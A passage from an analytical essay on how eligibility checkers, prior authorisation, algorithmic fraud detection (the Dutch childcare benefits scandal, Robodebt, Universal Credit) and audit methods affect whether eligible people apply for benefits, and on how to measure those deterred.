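Benefit agencies also offer online eligibility checkers like the ones lenders use. These can discourage someone from applying without creating a file, which Indiana's claimants at least had. If the checker's answer is wrong, she is unlikely to find out, because she would need to know the rules she was using the checker to learn.

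In *Exposing Error in Poverty Management Technology*, Escher and Banovic (2020) developed a way to audit an eligibility checker without permission. They chose Pennsylvania's "Do I Qualify?" website, which covered five types of benefit and appeared beside the button for the official application. The state refused to show them the website's code, so they tested the site from outside in September 2019.

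The researchers began with census records of Pennsylvania households, with names removed, and used statistical models and other estimates to fill in four details that the census doesn't collect. A script then entered each household's details into the website and saved the answers, which took about 11.5 seconds per household. A researcher with degrees in law and computer science turned the benefit rules into code. Wherever the website and the coded rules disagreed, there was probably an error.

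| Benefit | Eligible according to the website | Eligible according to the coded rules | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidised child care | 0 | 3,198 to 4,641 | Rejected every household |
| Food aid | 21,071 | 21,568 to 26,945 | Counted schoolchildren's earnings |
| Free or cheaper school meals | 4,230 | 3,310 | Accepted 939 households that did not qualify |
| Cash assistance | 2,266 | Not reported | Rejected grandparents raising grandchildren |
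| Health coverage | 68,603 | Not reported | Sent people over 65 to the wrong programme |

*Out of 68,983 test households. The ranges reflect stricter and looser versions of the rules, because the website did not ask for everything the full rules require.*

The child care result was so extreme that Escher and Banovic entered ten of the eligible families by hand to check that their script wasn't at fault, and the website rejected all ten.

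The food aid error was harder to spot. In one test family of four, the parents earned $39,000 and their 16-year-old son earned $5,000. The rules ignore the earnings of a child who is still at school, so the family qualified under the $41,200 income limit. The website rejected them, but accepted them when a researcher changed the son's earnings to zero. Errors like this affected at least 497 test households. The upper figure of almost 5,900 is too high because the looser version of the rules was designed to let in some households that would fail the full test.

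The website was also far too generous at times. It classed a family of five with an income of $828,500 as eligible for free or cheaper school meals, although the limit was $55,815. Escher and Banovic argue that a checker should err towards telling people they qualify, since filling in an unnecessary form does much less harm than going without food or medical care. That seems right for families close to the limit, although Escher and Banovic acknowledge that applying can be stressful and intrusive, and that a refusal is disappointing.

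These figures describe test households, not visitors to the website. Eligible families made up about 5% to 7% of the test households for child care, but they were probably a much larger share of the people who asked about it there. If all those families had believed the answer, none would have applied.

Nobody knows how many parents believed the wrong answers. Escher and Banovic cite evidence that people tend to rely on government websites even when the information is wrong, but they did not study real users and say more research is needed on whether wrong answers put people off. Some parents will have applied anyway because a friend or a nursery told them they qualified. The audit establishes that the website gave bad advice on a large scale, which is enough reason to fix it, but it can't show how many parents the advice deterred from applying.

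All of these errors were mistakes in ordinary code, not machine learning. Testing the code on a short list of families with known answers would have caught the worst of them.

### Prescriptions that nobody requested

Prior authorisation requires a doctor to get an insurer's approval before the insurer will pay for a treatment. The doctor has to fill in a form, but the patient may go without the treatment if the doctor decides the form isn't worth the trouble.

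Brot, Burn and colleagues (2024), in *Rationing Medicine Through Bureaucracy*, studied the effect of prior authorisation on prescription drugs in Medicare, the American public insurance programme that mainly covers people over 65. Private insurers run the drug plans and decide which drugs need approval. Medicare randomly moves some people on low incomes to another plan if theirs closes or becomes too expensive, unless they choose one themselves. About 91% stay in the assigned plan. They pay almost nothing for covered drugs, so price differences between plans hardly matter.

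Brot and colleagues compared similar people in the same region and year, some of whom needed approval for a particular drug and some of whom did not. Using records from 2007 to 2015, they found that requiring approval reduced the number of people taking a drug by 26.9%. About half of the patients who missed out took a related drug instead, and the other half took none. The insurers' forms mostly went by fax in those years, so the study isn't about AI.

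The 26.9% includes patients whose insurer refused a request and patients whose doctor never made one. The study can't separate the two groups because its estimate is based on prescriptions that pharmacies filled. Brot and colleagues took refusal rates from earlier research when they estimated the cost of the paperwork. Simple arithmetic can still show how the two groups are related. Suppose 100 patients would take a drug if it needed no approval, and every approved prescription is filled. A 26.9% drop means that about 73 of them take the drug when approval is required.

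| Requests finally refused | Requests made | Patients refused | Patients whose doctor never asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77 | 4 | 23 |
| 10% | 81 | 8 | 19 |
| 20% | 91 | 18 | 9 |

*The refusal rates are illustrative.*

For refusals to explain all of the loss, insurers would have to refuse about 27% of requests. The lower the actual refusal rate, the more of the loss must come from requests that nobody made. Brot and colleagues similarly reject the claim that high approval rates mean prior authorisation has little effect. An auditor who saw a 95% approval rate might conclude that the rule was harmless, even though it had stopped more than a quarter of patients from taking the drug.

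A missing request isn't always a loss to the patient, since a doctor who knows the insurer's criteria may switch to a cheaper drug that works as well. The effect was somewhat smaller for types of drug that bring large benefits, but somewhat larger for non-white and older patients. Brot and colleagues' estimates of the effects on health were too imprecise to rule out either serious harm or a real improvement.

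### Medicare's trial of AI in prior authorisation

In January 2026 Medicare began a trial, called WISeR, that extends prior authorisation to more services in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. It is due to run until the end of 2031. Private companies use AI and other software to help assess requests for services such as steroid injections for back pain, some neck surgery and implanted nerve stimulators. The software can't refuse a request without review by a clinician. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, set out the plan in *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025).

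According to KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model*, a US House committee voted in September 2025 to block funding for the trial, but the spending law signed in February 2026 did not include the ban.

CMS plans to track measures including the number of requests, how many the companies approve or refuse, how long decisions take, how often doctors resubmit or appeal, and whether decisions follow Medicare's coverage rules. It also intends to survey doctors and patients who deal with the companies, and to monitor outcomes such as emergency visits and deaths. An independent evaluation will look at costs and quality of care.

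None of the listed measures counts requests that doctors never make. Suppose doctors in one state used to perform 1,000 of a certain procedure each year. Under WISeR they request 700, and the company approves 630 and refuses 70. The company's figures include a 10% refusal rate and a date and reason for each refusal, but they omit the 300 procedures that doctors no longer request.

The companies have no direct financial reason to cause that drop. CMS pays them a share of the savings from requests they refuse that are not later approved, so in this example they would earn money on the 70 and nothing on the 300. A company that deterred doctors from making requests would lose business. But it would not be penalised for failing to notice that doctors had stopped asking, unless the drop affected one of the quality measures. Surveys of people who use the process are unlikely to reach a patient whose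 doctor never mentioned the treatment.

An evaluator could still estimate the missing requests, because Medicare has years of payment records for these services. KFF analysed such records from 2019 to 2025 for the six states. The evaluator would have to compare the fall in each service with the trend in similar states outside the trial, then subtract the refusals. The calculation has to count all treatments delivered, because doctors can also treat patients without requesting approval, in which case CMS has the claim reviewed before payment.

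Tracking health outcomes could also help if the evaluator includes everyone in the region who might have needed the service. Tracking only patients whose requests were refused would miss harm to the others. CMS's plan describes the clinical measures as broad and leaves the evaluation's design open, so either approach is possible.

It would be harder to tell whether AI was responsible for any drop. CMS chose services that did not already need approval under its existing programmes, so WISeR introduced the requirement and the software together. A comparison with other states would measure their combined effect. To isolate the AI's effect, CMS would have to send some requests to reviewers who use the software and others to reviewers who don't, and tell doctors in advance which kind they would get.

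CMS has some reassuring evidence about prior authorisation without AI. An evaluation of an earlier programme covering regular, non-emergency ambulance trips found no increase in emergency care, hospital stays or deaths, even though Medicare had refused some requests. This result may not carry over to WISeR, because having to find another way to a routine appointment is different from going without spinal surgery.

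### Do hurdles keep out the people who need help least?

In 1982, Nichols and Zeckhauser made a respectable economic argument for hurdles. If applying takes effort, people who would gain little from a benefit won't bother, and the money goes to those who need it more. In the earlier formula, making it harder to apply (raising c) mostly deters people for whom the benefit has a low value (V).

The argument depends on the burden of applying being about the same for everyone. Suppose a benefit is worth $1,000 to a very poor person and $200 to someone who is just eligible. If the time and stress of filling in a form are a $300 burden for each of them, the form will deter only the second person. But if the poorer person has a disability or no reliable phone, the same form might be a $1,200 burden for her, and she won't apply either.

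Studies of food aid have found that hurdles can either improve or worsen targeting. Wu and Meyer cite Finkelstein and Notowidigdo, who found that the burden of applying improved targeting among first-time applicants, and Homonoff and Somerville, who found the opposite at renewal. Both effects occurred at the same time in Indiana. Wu and Meyer attribute this to hurdles removing both the people with the least need and those with the most, who are concentrated at different stages. People with modest needs move in and out of programmes, so they are more common among new applicants, whereas those in greatest need stay longer and have to renew repeatedly.

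Indiana also made fewer overpayments after 2008, relative to the rest of the country, so some of the people kept out were probably ineligible. A programme might reasonably accept a few more wrongful refusals in return for far fewer wrongful awards. But Wu and Meyer found that the wrongful losses fell mostly on needier people, which makes that a poor trade-off. Counties with high poverty rates also lost about 8 percentage points more of their food aid recipients than otherwise similar automated counties.

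Prior authorisation is easier to defend because a doctor's form gives the insurer information about who needs the drug. Brot and colleagues think this is why research on such reviews has been more favourable than research on hurdles for claimants. They estimate that prior authorisation reduced annual drug spending by about $96 for each person in the programme and added only $10 in paperwork costs.

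Whether the policy was worthwhile depends on which patients missed out on drugs. If they were the ones who valued the drugs least, the lost drugs were worth about $56 a year per person, which is less than the saving. If they were a random mix, the lost drugs were worth $207, and the policy did more harm than good. Brot and colleagues can't tell which figure is more accurate. Both could be too low, because they are inferred from how people responded to prices, and people with little money may not buy a drug even when they badly need it.

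Even a well-targeted hurdle burdens the people who get over it. Families in Indiana who kept their food aid still had to wait on hold and resubmit their documents. A comparison of who got in and who didn't leaves out that effort. It also equates "less needy" with "undeserving", although a family just below the income limit is as entitled to apply as anyone else.

### Automation that removes the hurdle

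Software can also do some of the paperwork that puts people off applying. In one experiment that Wu and Meyer cite, Bettinger and colleagues had the tax preparation firm H&R Block use families' tax information to fill in much of the application for American student aid, while a member of staff helped with the rest. More of the students went on to college. Giving families information about aid without helping them with the form made no detectable difference, which suggests that the paperwork was an obstacle. The experiment did not separate the effect of the pre-filled answers from that of the staff member's help.

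Automatic enrolment goes further by removing the need to choose a plan. Brot and colleagues cite research by Shepard and Wagner on subsidised health insurance in Massachusetts, where the state had been choosing a plan for eligible people who did not pick one themselves. When it stopped, enrolment fell by about a third. The people lost were disproportionately young and healthy, as the targeting argument would predict, but also disproportionately poor. Because healthy people cost little to insure, keeping them out saved less money than the drop in enrolment suggests.

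Britain tested automatic payment in 2010–11 with Pension Credit, which tops up the incomes of poorer pensioners. The Department for Work and Pensions used its records to find people who seemed to be entitled but had not claimed. It paid some of them for 12 weeks without an application, so they received the money whatever had kept them from claiming. When the payments stopped, they had to apply in the usual way, and most did not. The temporary payment evidently did little about whatever had stopped them from applying, so an agency that wants the higher take-up to last would have to keep paying automatically.

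Paying benefits automatically, without a claim, is only as reliable as the agency's records. An agency can match tax, pension and benefit files to find people who probably qualify, but it may not know about savings, a new partner or someone who has moved in. Some people will therefore receive money they aren't entitled to, and the agency has to decide in advance whether to ask for it back. It will miss others because they barely appear in any file, and they may be among the people who need the benefit most. They would still need a way to claim, and probably someone to help them.

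## Fraud detection and the fear of claiming benefits

Agencies that overpay a benefit usually ask for the money back, and some people would rather go without the benefit than risk having to repay it. They may find the form easy and expect approval, but they worry about a debt or an accusation of fraud a year later. In the earlier formula, this fear is q × L, the chance of bad treatment multiplied by what a person would lose.

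### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Working parents in the Netherlands can claim a benefit that covers part of their childcare costs. The government pays it in advance based on estimates, then checks the details and reclaims any excess. SEO Economisch Onderzoek, a research institute that evaluated Dutch benefits for the finance ministry, says repayment problems are inherent in this design.

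From 2013 the tax administration also used a self-learning model to score applications for the risk of error or fraud. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), an official reviewed the highest-scoring applications without learning why they had scored high. Until 2018 the score depended partly on whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, which the Dutch data protection authority later found discriminatory.

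A high score only triggered a check. The way officials responded to mistakes is what ruined families. For example, if a parent couldn't prove that she had paid her small share of the childcare bill, officials could reclaim the whole year's benefit. Debts reached tens of thousands of euros. The parent had already spent the money on childcare, and might have bought less if she had known she would pay full price, so a reclaim did more than take back money she shouldn't have had. Officials also labelled many parents as deliberate or grossly negligent offenders, which barred them from an affordable repayment plan.

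The country's highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing approach until October 2019. A parliamentary committee condemned the treatment of parents in December 2020, and the government resigned a month later. Stem van Ouders, a parents' group, wrote in its press release *Ouders vrezen voor kinderopvangtoeslag* (2025) that the scandal hit more than 43,500 parents hard. Simonse notes in *Financial stress by design* (2024) that victims still suffered hardship, anxiety, depression and ill health years later.

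The model did not select all of these families. Fraud teams also investigated whole childcare agencies and stopped payments to hundreds of parents at once because they suspected the agency.

### Did the fear spread?

Eerenberg (2026), the Dutch state secretary for finance, acknowledged in a written answer to parliament that some parents hold back from applying because they fear having to repay. Repayment demands can still be very large. Parents must work to qualify, and if one partner turns out not to have worked, the family has to return everything. In 2024 the average demand for this reason was €6,772 and the largest was almost €53,000, though provisional figures show only 443 such demands.

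Interviews support the state secretary's view. Simonse, Vanderveen and colleagues (2023), in *Social security or insecurity*, spoke to 31 members of financially vulnerable households in two large Dutch cities. The main reason they gave for not claiming benefits was fear of having to repay them.

A broader survey found much less sign of it. In *Psychological barriers to take-up of healthcare and child support benefits*, Simonse, Knoef and colleagues (2023) report a July 2020 survey of 905 people who appeared to qualify for one or both benefits. Among people eligible for the healthcare benefit, those who didn't claim were somewhat more afraid of having to repay it than those who did. For child support, claimants were more afraid, perhaps because they had something to repay. After adjustment for income, perceived need and other factors, fear did not significantly explain who claimed either benefit.

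That adjustment compares people who feel equally sure that they qualify, but people who feared having to repay the healthcare benefit also tended to doubt that they qualified. If the fear caused the doubt, the adjustment hides part of the fear's effect. The doubt could also have caused the fear, since people who aren't sure they qualify have good reason to expect a repayment demand.

In the survey, 31% of eligible people did not claim the healthcare benefit and 41% did not claim child support, about two to three times the rates in earlier research. The researchers suggested that publicity about the scandal might have contributed, but official records don't show a jump of that size. *Onbenut recht* (Verberk, Hofland and colleagues, 2025), a study for the government's economic research agency, found that non-take-up of the healthcare benefit rose only from about 11% in 2018 to 12% in 2021.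 For child support, it fell from almost 15% in 2016 to 8.5% in 2021. The survey's high rates are therefore probably due more to its method than to the scandal, though the records can't rule out a smaller effect or one that came after 2021.

About a quarter of people entitled to the rent benefit don't claim it. Verberk and colleagues did not study why, but they found that self-employed people, whose income is hard to predict, claim less often. That finding is consistent with a fear of having to repay the benefit.

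*Monitor niet-gebruik toeslagen* (Vroonhof, Fris and colleagues, 2025) gives the official estimate of non-take-up for the childcare benefit itself, which is just 3.4%, also for 2021. The rate was 4.2% among families with a joint income under €40,000 and 2.4% among those above. The other benefits show the reverse pattern, with people on higher incomes less likely to claim.

The 3.4% leaves out the parents who may be most afraid to claim. Vroonhof and colleagues counted parents as eligible only if they said they used registered childcare, because the benefit requires it. A mother who keeps her child at home because she doesn't dare claim is therefore not counted as someone who failed to claim.

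Surveys of parents' feelings don't fill that gap. In October 2025, 65% of the 6,790 parents who answered a poll by Stem van Ouders said the benefit caused them stress or fear, and 58% called the scandal an important reason. The group campaigns for a simpler system and didn't explain in its press release how it found the participants. Many of them were evidently using childcare despite their fear, since most said it was their household's biggest expense.

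Some parents in the city of Groningen hesitate to use childcare even when it is free. A childcare worker there told Trouw (2024) that winning over families who distrust official bodies takes a lot of effort, and that victims of the scandal live in the neighbourhood. Free childcare carries no risk of a repayment demand, so if the scandal explains this reluctance, it has damaged trust in more than the benefit. But the worker also said that many parents don't learn what schools expect of a new pupil until they enrol their child, and these parents may not see the need for childcare.

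### A repayment demand in a game

Simonse ran two experiments to isolate the effect of a repayment demand, with 193 and 279 British participants from Prolific. Each participant managed an imaginary household whose salary didn't cover its expenses, with a benefit making up the difference. After six simulated months, some learned that they had to repay £1,500. Everyone then decided whether to keep receiving the benefit.

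| What happened after six months | Gave up the benefit, experiment 1 | Gave up the benefit, experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6% | 9% |
| Repayment demand | 35% | 31% |
| Garage bill for the same amount | Not tested | 4% |

The demand increased the share who gave up the benefit by 29 percentage points in one experiment and 22 in the other, each with a margin of error of about 11 points. The garage bill had no such effect, so losing £1,500 was not enough to put people off. In the first experiment, the demand did not leave participants poorer than the comparison group, because they had received an extra £250 a month for six months and the demand took back exactly that amount.

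Giving up the benefit was a bad decision within the game, because it left the household unable to cover its expenses and cost the participant a £1 bonus. Real claimants have far more at stake, which could make them either more afraid of repayment or less willing to go without the money. They can also report a change in income to avoid a repayment demand, which participants couldn't. The participants' average income was over £3,000 a month, so few of them can have depended on benefits as much as the household they were managing.

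The experiments are nonetheless the strongest evidence that repayment demands can cause people to stop claiming. They don't show how people react to an accusation of fraud or to a decision by an algorithm, because the game included neither. They also concern people who already had the benefit, not those deciding whether to apply.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme used much simpler software than the Dutch risk model. Unemployed people and students on benefits had to report their earnings every fortnight. From 2015 the government compared these reports with tax records, which usually showed only a yearly total. If a person didn't explain a discrepancy, the system divided the yearly total by 26 and treated the result as their actual income each fortnight.

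Suppose a student earned A$26,000 between July and December, the first half of the Australian tax year, then lost her job and claimed benefits from January to June. She truthfully reported no earnings while on benefits. Averaging would give her an income of A$1,000 for every fortnight of the year, so the system would calculate that she had been overpaid for six months. People in her position had to prove otherwise, often with payslips from years before.

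The government stopped using averaging in November 2019, as a court case was about to expose it as unlawful. A later class action established that the government had wrongly demanded at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) called the scheme "crude and cruel" and found that it had made many people feel like criminals.

| | Dutch childcare benefit | Robodebt |
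|---|---|---|
| Software | Scored applications, partly by nationality | Calculated debts from averaged income, on a huge scale |
| Rules | Full repayment for small mistakes | The law did not allow debts based on averages alone |
| Officials | Suspected whole groups of parents and refused repayment plans | Went ahead despite legal advice and left people to disprove their debts |

In the Dutch case, the repayment rule did more damage than the model. If parents had owed only the amount in dispute, a wrong risk score would have led to an intrusive check and often a small bill. Without the model, the rule would still have ruined families whom officials picked by hand. Software was more central to Robodebt because it replaced the staff who used to check discrepancies before raising a debt, but people chose to calculate the debts by income averaging. The Royal Commission found that government lawyers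 had warned in 2014 that averaging was inconsistent with the law, and that officials left this out of the proposal that went to cabinet.

Some of the 433,000 people probably avoided claiming afterwards, but there is no good estimate of how many. In 2024 Simonse knew of no quantitative study from any country on whether repayment demands reduce later claiming. The total number of claimants doesn't show how many people stayed away, because the pandemic began months after averaging stopped and roughly doubled the number of Australians on unemployment payments.

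### Universal Credit

Britain's Universal Credit replaced six benefits with one monthly payment, which software adjusts using the wages that employers report to the tax authority. The Department for Work and Pensions wanted these adjustments to prevent the large overpayments that had occurred when people estimated their own income for the year ahead, so in principle they should make repayment demands rarer.

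But the calculation depends on when wages arrive. Bennett, Currie and Podoletz (2024), in *Universal Credit*, explain that each claimant has a fixed monthly assessment period, such as the 25th of one month to the 24th of the next. Suppose her employer pays her on the 25th. If that is a Sunday and the employer pays two days early, two wages fall in one period and none in the next, and her benefit can drop sharply. Since 2020 officials have been able to move a monthly wage to the right period. The 44 recipients they interviewed in 2022 and 2023 described lost time, lost money and emotional strain. Those with jobs could lose income or fall into debt because of how the system calculated their payments.

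Griffiths, in *Universal Credit and Automated Decision Making*, points out that claimants also have reason to be wary because they now have to repay overpayments caused by the DWP's own mistakes, which was not always true under the earlier system. A claimant can therefore end up in debt even if she reports everything correctly.

For *Precarious Experiences*, Watson, Parnaby and Kharrufa (2024) interviewed 11 people and surveyed another 66 online. They conclude that the online Universal Credit system can add to an imbalance of power between claimants and the state. Unlike Griffiths, they say that Universal Credit makes no automated decisions except to prevent fraud. They and Griffiths disagree mainly over whether working out a payment from wage records counts as a decision.

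These studies show that the system makes life harder for some claimants, but not how many people it keeps from claiming. Everyone in them had claimed benefits, and 68 of the 77 people in Watson and colleagues' study were still claiming. The other nine may have left because of the system or because they found a job. An earlier British study by Garthwaite, which Simonse cites, found that people on long-term sickness benefits dreaded being reassessed, but it didn't establish that any of them gave up benefits as a result.

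### What a fairness check on claimants leaves out

The DWP also uses machine learning to look for fraud. One model flags suspicious requests for an advance, a loan that supports new claimants during the wait of at least five weeks for their first payment. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained the department's fairness analysis of the model, and the Guardian reported on it in December 2024. The analysis found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. It did not test some other characteristics, including race. The department said the model raised no immediate concern about discrimination because a member of staff always made the final decision.

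Even a complete analysis of this kind would cover only people who had made a claim, so its results can improve because people have stopped claiming. Suppose 1,000 disabled people and 1,000 others claim a benefit, and all of them are entitled to it. A model wrongly flags 100 of the disabled claimants and 50 of the others. An auditor would notice that disabled people are twice as likely to face a needless investigation. Suppose 60 of those 100 then find the investigation so distressing that they never claim again, while everyone else returns the next year. If the model flags the same people again, it wrongly flags 40 of the 940 remaining disabled claimants (4.3%) and 50 of the 1,000 others (5%). The auditor would no longer find that disabled people are flagged more often, because most of the disabled people who were wrongly flagged have stopped claiming.

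The department could detect this by checking whether people it had flagged and cleared claimed again less often than similar people it had never flagged. This comparison would still miss anyone who heard about the investigations from a neighbour and never claimed.

### Avoiding institutions that keep records

In *Surveillance and System Avoidance* (2014), the sociologist Sarah Brayne found a similar pattern among people who had dealt with the American police and courts. Brayne used two national surveys that had followed about 15,000 and 9,000 young people into adulthood. Those who had been stopped, arrested, convicted or jailed were less likely than others to use institutions that keep formal records, which Brayne calls "system avoidance". They were more likely to go without medical care they needed, and less likely to have a bank account or to be in work or education.

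Brayne also looked at volunteering and religious participation, which leave less of an official trail, to check whether people who had been in contact with the criminal justice system were less involved in society generally. On these measures, they were no less involved than others. The gap on the other measures also extended to people whom the police had only stopped, so time in prison wasn't the only cause.

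The comparison makes avoidance a plausible explanation but doesn't prove it. Many employers reject people with convictions, whereas churches rarely do, so exclusion by employers must explain some of the gap in employment. Lack of money or insurance can keep people from a doctor but not from a religious service. The police also don't stop people at random, and those they stop may differ in ways the surveys didn't record.

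If avoidance explains much of the pattern, it supports the idea that people who fear one part of the state will avoid other parts that might pass on information. The pattern doesn't show that algorithms cause this avoidance, because Brayne did not compare institutions with and without them. Fear of arrest is also different from fear of a debt. Research on immigrants offers evidence more directly about benefits. Simonse's review of 80 studies of non-take-up cites work by Heinrich and colleagues in which families avoided claiming because they thought it might harm their chances of citizenship.

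Only five of those 80 studies linked fear, mistrust or bad experiences to not claiming, and Simonse considers the evidence limited. An American experiment cited in Simonse and colleagues' survey paper also provides some evidence against a large effect. Bhargava and Manoli tried to reduce people's fear of a tax audit, but this did little to encourage them to claim a tax credit. The reassurance may have failed because people weren't afraid, or because they didn't believe it.

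### The case for checking claims

Agencies have good reasons to look for fraud. According to *Aanvragen van Toeslagen*, by Inspectie belastingen, toeslagen en douane, the Netherlands expects to pay out more than €22 billion in these benefits in 2026. Every 1% lost to fraud or error would therefore cost about €220 million. Griffiths reports that the DWP overpaid 9.4% of Universal Credit in 2019–20, or £1.7 billion, though this includes honest mistakes as well as fraud.

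Stricter checks can reduce fraud. Fraudsters had made an estimated 100,000 false claims for Universal Credit advances, many without meeting anyone from the DWP. In September 2019 the department began to require an interview in person, and fraud fell. When it dropped the requirement during the pandemic, fraud surged again. Some of the people who stop claiming when an agency tightens its checks were therefore never entitled. But a genuine claimant who couldn't get to the interview, or was afraid to go, would have disappeared from the figures in the same way. A fall in claims doesn't show how many of the people who stopped claiming were entitled.

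The Dutch government used a separate system called SyRI to search for fraud until a court ruled against it in 2020. According to *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2025), SyRI apparently never uncovered much fraud.

Agencies also argue that taxpayers will support generous benefits only if they trust that the money goes to the right people. That is plausible, but a benefit can also lose public support if many entitled people are afraid to claim it.

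An agency can address errors without frightening people. The Dutch benefits office now matches its records with other agencies' data to warn parents who may not meet the work requirement, before a large debt builds up. In 2024 it sent about 1,000 such warnings. According to Eerenberg, 17% of the recipients changed their details, and about a third of those avoided a repayment demand. That is only about 50 or 60 families, but the warnings use much the same kind of data matching as a fraud check to protect claimants from debt.

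The Dutch government plans to remove the risk from 2029 by paying childcare providers directly. If a parent stops qualifying, she will lose future support but won't have to repay what the provider has already received. More low-income parents may then use childcare, but an increase wouldn't prove that fear had kept them away, because the government also plans to cover 96% of the cost, up to a maximum hourly rate, for all working parents.

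## How to measure who is missing

Collecting more data on claimants makes an agency's figures more precise, but the figures still leave out the people it frightened off. If a tool influences who applies, then comparing male and female applicants means comparing two groups that the tool has already helped select. Increasing the sample from a thousand applications to ten million doesn't fix this. Neither does adjusting for qualifications, because that removes only the differences that somebody recorded.

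### A lesson from police records

Political scientists have addressed the same problem in research on policing. *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing* (Knox, Lowe and Mummolo, 2020) points out that American police records cover the people officers stopped but not those they saw and ignored.

Suppose officers see 100 minority and 100 white civilians committing assault, and stop them all. They also see 300 jaywalkers from each group but stop only the minority ones. They use force on 20% of the assault suspects and 2% of the jaywalkers they stop. The records show force in 26 of 400 minority stops (6.5%) and 20 of 100 white stops (20%). An analyst might conclude that the police were harsher on white people, although both groups behaved the same way and the police used force against more minority civilians.

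Control variables often can't correct this bias, because officers also act on suspicions they don't record. When Knox and colleagues reanalysed records from New York City, the usual method implied that 10% of the uses of force against Black and Hispanic civilians were discriminatory. Their corrected estimate was 39%. The correction relied on an outside estimate of how many stops of minority civilians would not have happened if the civilian had been white. They add that researchers could calculate the overall effect of race on the use of force if they also knew the total number of encounters with minority civilians and with white civilians. In hiring, the equivalent numbers are how many eligible people there are in each group.

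In *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination*, Gaebler, Cai and colleagues (2020) replied that incomplete records can still answer a narrower question. Their example is a prosecutor who decides whether to charge people the police have arrested. Even if the arrests were biased, a researcher can test the prosecutor for bias by comparing cases that match in everything the prosecutor saw except race. This requires an assumption they call subset ignorability. Among arrested people with the same recorded details, those of different races would have to be equally likely to face charges if the prosecutor believed they were the same race.

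Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020) answered in *Can Racial Bias in Policing Be Credibly Estimated* that this condition would hold only if separate biases happened to cancel out exactly. In the example above, officers would have to be as violent towards jaywalkers as towards assault suspects.

Bias against the people being assessed is easier to test for in hiring software than in policing, because a scoring model uses only the data it receives, while an officer may act on a suspicion that was never recorded. An auditor with access to the model can change an applicant's recorded sex, run it again and see whether the score changes. But this test shows only how the tool treats people who applied, and a tool can pass it while deterring half of the eligible women from applying.

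Zhao, Keele and colleagues (2020), in *A note on post-treatment selection in studying racial discrimination in policing*, found a way to answer the wider question with less information. They multiply the ratio in the records by a "bias factor", which compares a group's share of the records with its share of the population. In hiring, the same formula gives the access ratio:

women's access ÷ men's access = selection ratio × (women per man among applicants ÷ women per man among eligible people)

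An auditor therefore needs to know what share of the eligible population is female, but not how many people are eligible. In the opening example, 240 women and 400 men applied, or 0.6 women per man. If equal numbers of women and men were eligible and the selection ratio was 1.00, the access ratio was 0.6. This result is sensitive to the assumed share of women, and would be 0.73 if women were 45% of the eligible population.

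A better-known gap in lenders' data is that they learn whether an applicant repays only if they approve the loan. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) examines this problem, and one remedy it considers is predicting the missing outcomes from applicants' recorded details. That can't work for people who never applied, because the lender has no details about them.

### Counting the eligible population

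The cheapest method uses published statistics. An auditor lists the real requirements of a job, uses a census or labour force survey to find how many men and women meet them, and compares each gender's share of this qualified group with its share of applicants.

In Barcelona, women made up 51.5% of the employment agency's candidates and 47.6% of the labour force, so they were about 1.17 times as likely as men to be in the agency's records. That estimate may be unreliable because the reported figures for missing gender data conflict. Galdón-Clavell reports that 24% of records lacked the candidate's gender, in which case women's true share could be anywhere from 39% to 63%. But the audit also counts more than 240,000 entries each for men and women out of about 497,000, which leaves only about 3% without a gender. Anyone using the comparison would need to know which figure applies.

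A benchmark also depends on how the auditor defines its boundaries. Women's share of candidates in real estate and architecture was 26 percentage points below their share of the labour market, but the agency's sectors only roughly matched the official ones. Even a perfect benchmark can't distinguish people deterred by a tool from people who never heard of the job or didn't want it.

Benefits have written rules, so researchers can estimate eligibility household by household, a method called microsimulation. In *Mind vs Matter*, Vella and Richiardi (2024) ran answers from a British survey that follows the same households over time through UKMOD, a computer model of the tax and benefit rules. They compared what each household was entitled to with what it reported receiving. They found that people who had claimed before were more likely to claim again, even after adjusting for lasting differences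 between people. Someone who is put off making a first claim may therefore go without the benefit for years.

The method works best when many people are missing. Suppose the model counts 1,000 households as eligible, but 50 don't qualify and so don't claim. If 95% of the other 950 claim, the researcher will measure non-take-up of nearly 10% when the true figure is 5%. If only half of them claim, the same mistake raises the estimate from 50% to 52.5%. According to the National Academies' *Behavioral Economics* (2023), a review of research for American policymakers, take-up of many US programmes is too low for small errors of this kind to explain.

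Surveys also miss some of the people who are most important to count. Tres Vilanova (2024) warns in *Why Do Eligible Individuals Fail to Enrol in Government Social Benefits?*, a review of research from several continents, that people who don't claim benefits are often absent from both government records and survey samples. Estimates based on these sources tend to leave out the people hardest to reach.

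### Logging where people stop

An employer can count how many people open an advertisement, start the form, finish each page and submit. Suppose 1,000 people start, 650 reach the page that introduces a recorded interview, and 300 complete the interview. The employer can then see where the largest share of people drop out and look there first. Most websites already collect this information, so the method costs little.

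Site logs measure abandonment but not deterrence, since people who never visit the site don't appear in them. They also don't show why people left, although comparing the interview with another step of similar length helps a little. Someone who starts on her phone and finishes on a laptop may appear in the logs as two people, one of whom gave up.

The hardest part is finding out which groups are leaving. Employers often ask about sex, race and disability at the end of a form, so they don't get this information from people who quit earlier. Moving optional questions to the start would help, although they may cause some people to leave.

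### Running a trial

An employer has to vary the process at random to find out whether a tool causes people to leave. In the Hirevue trial, Avery and colleagues randomised people only after they had applied, so they knew the qualifications and sex of everyone who later dropped out. They also randomised men and women separately, which kept the groups balanced by sex.

That design can't detect people who would have been put off by the advertisement. Detecting them requires varying the advertisement itself. *The Gender of Opportunity* (Gorny, Nieken and Trenkle, 2026) reports an experiment on a large German job platform that changed some job titles from the masculine form, which German traditionally uses for everyone, to a gender-fair form. Women's applications for business and management jobs rose by about half, and men's did not fall. Women also clicked on the advertisements more, so the title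 had an effect before anyone reached an application form. The experiment did not involve AI, but a platform could test a sentence about AI assessment in the same way.

A jobseeker may see both versions of an advertisement, which complicates the trial. The platform can avoid this by showing everyone in a town the same version, but people in the same town tend to behave alike, so each person provides less information. With 50 people per town and a correlation of 0.02 between people in the same town, the trial needs about twice as many people as it would if they were assigned individually.

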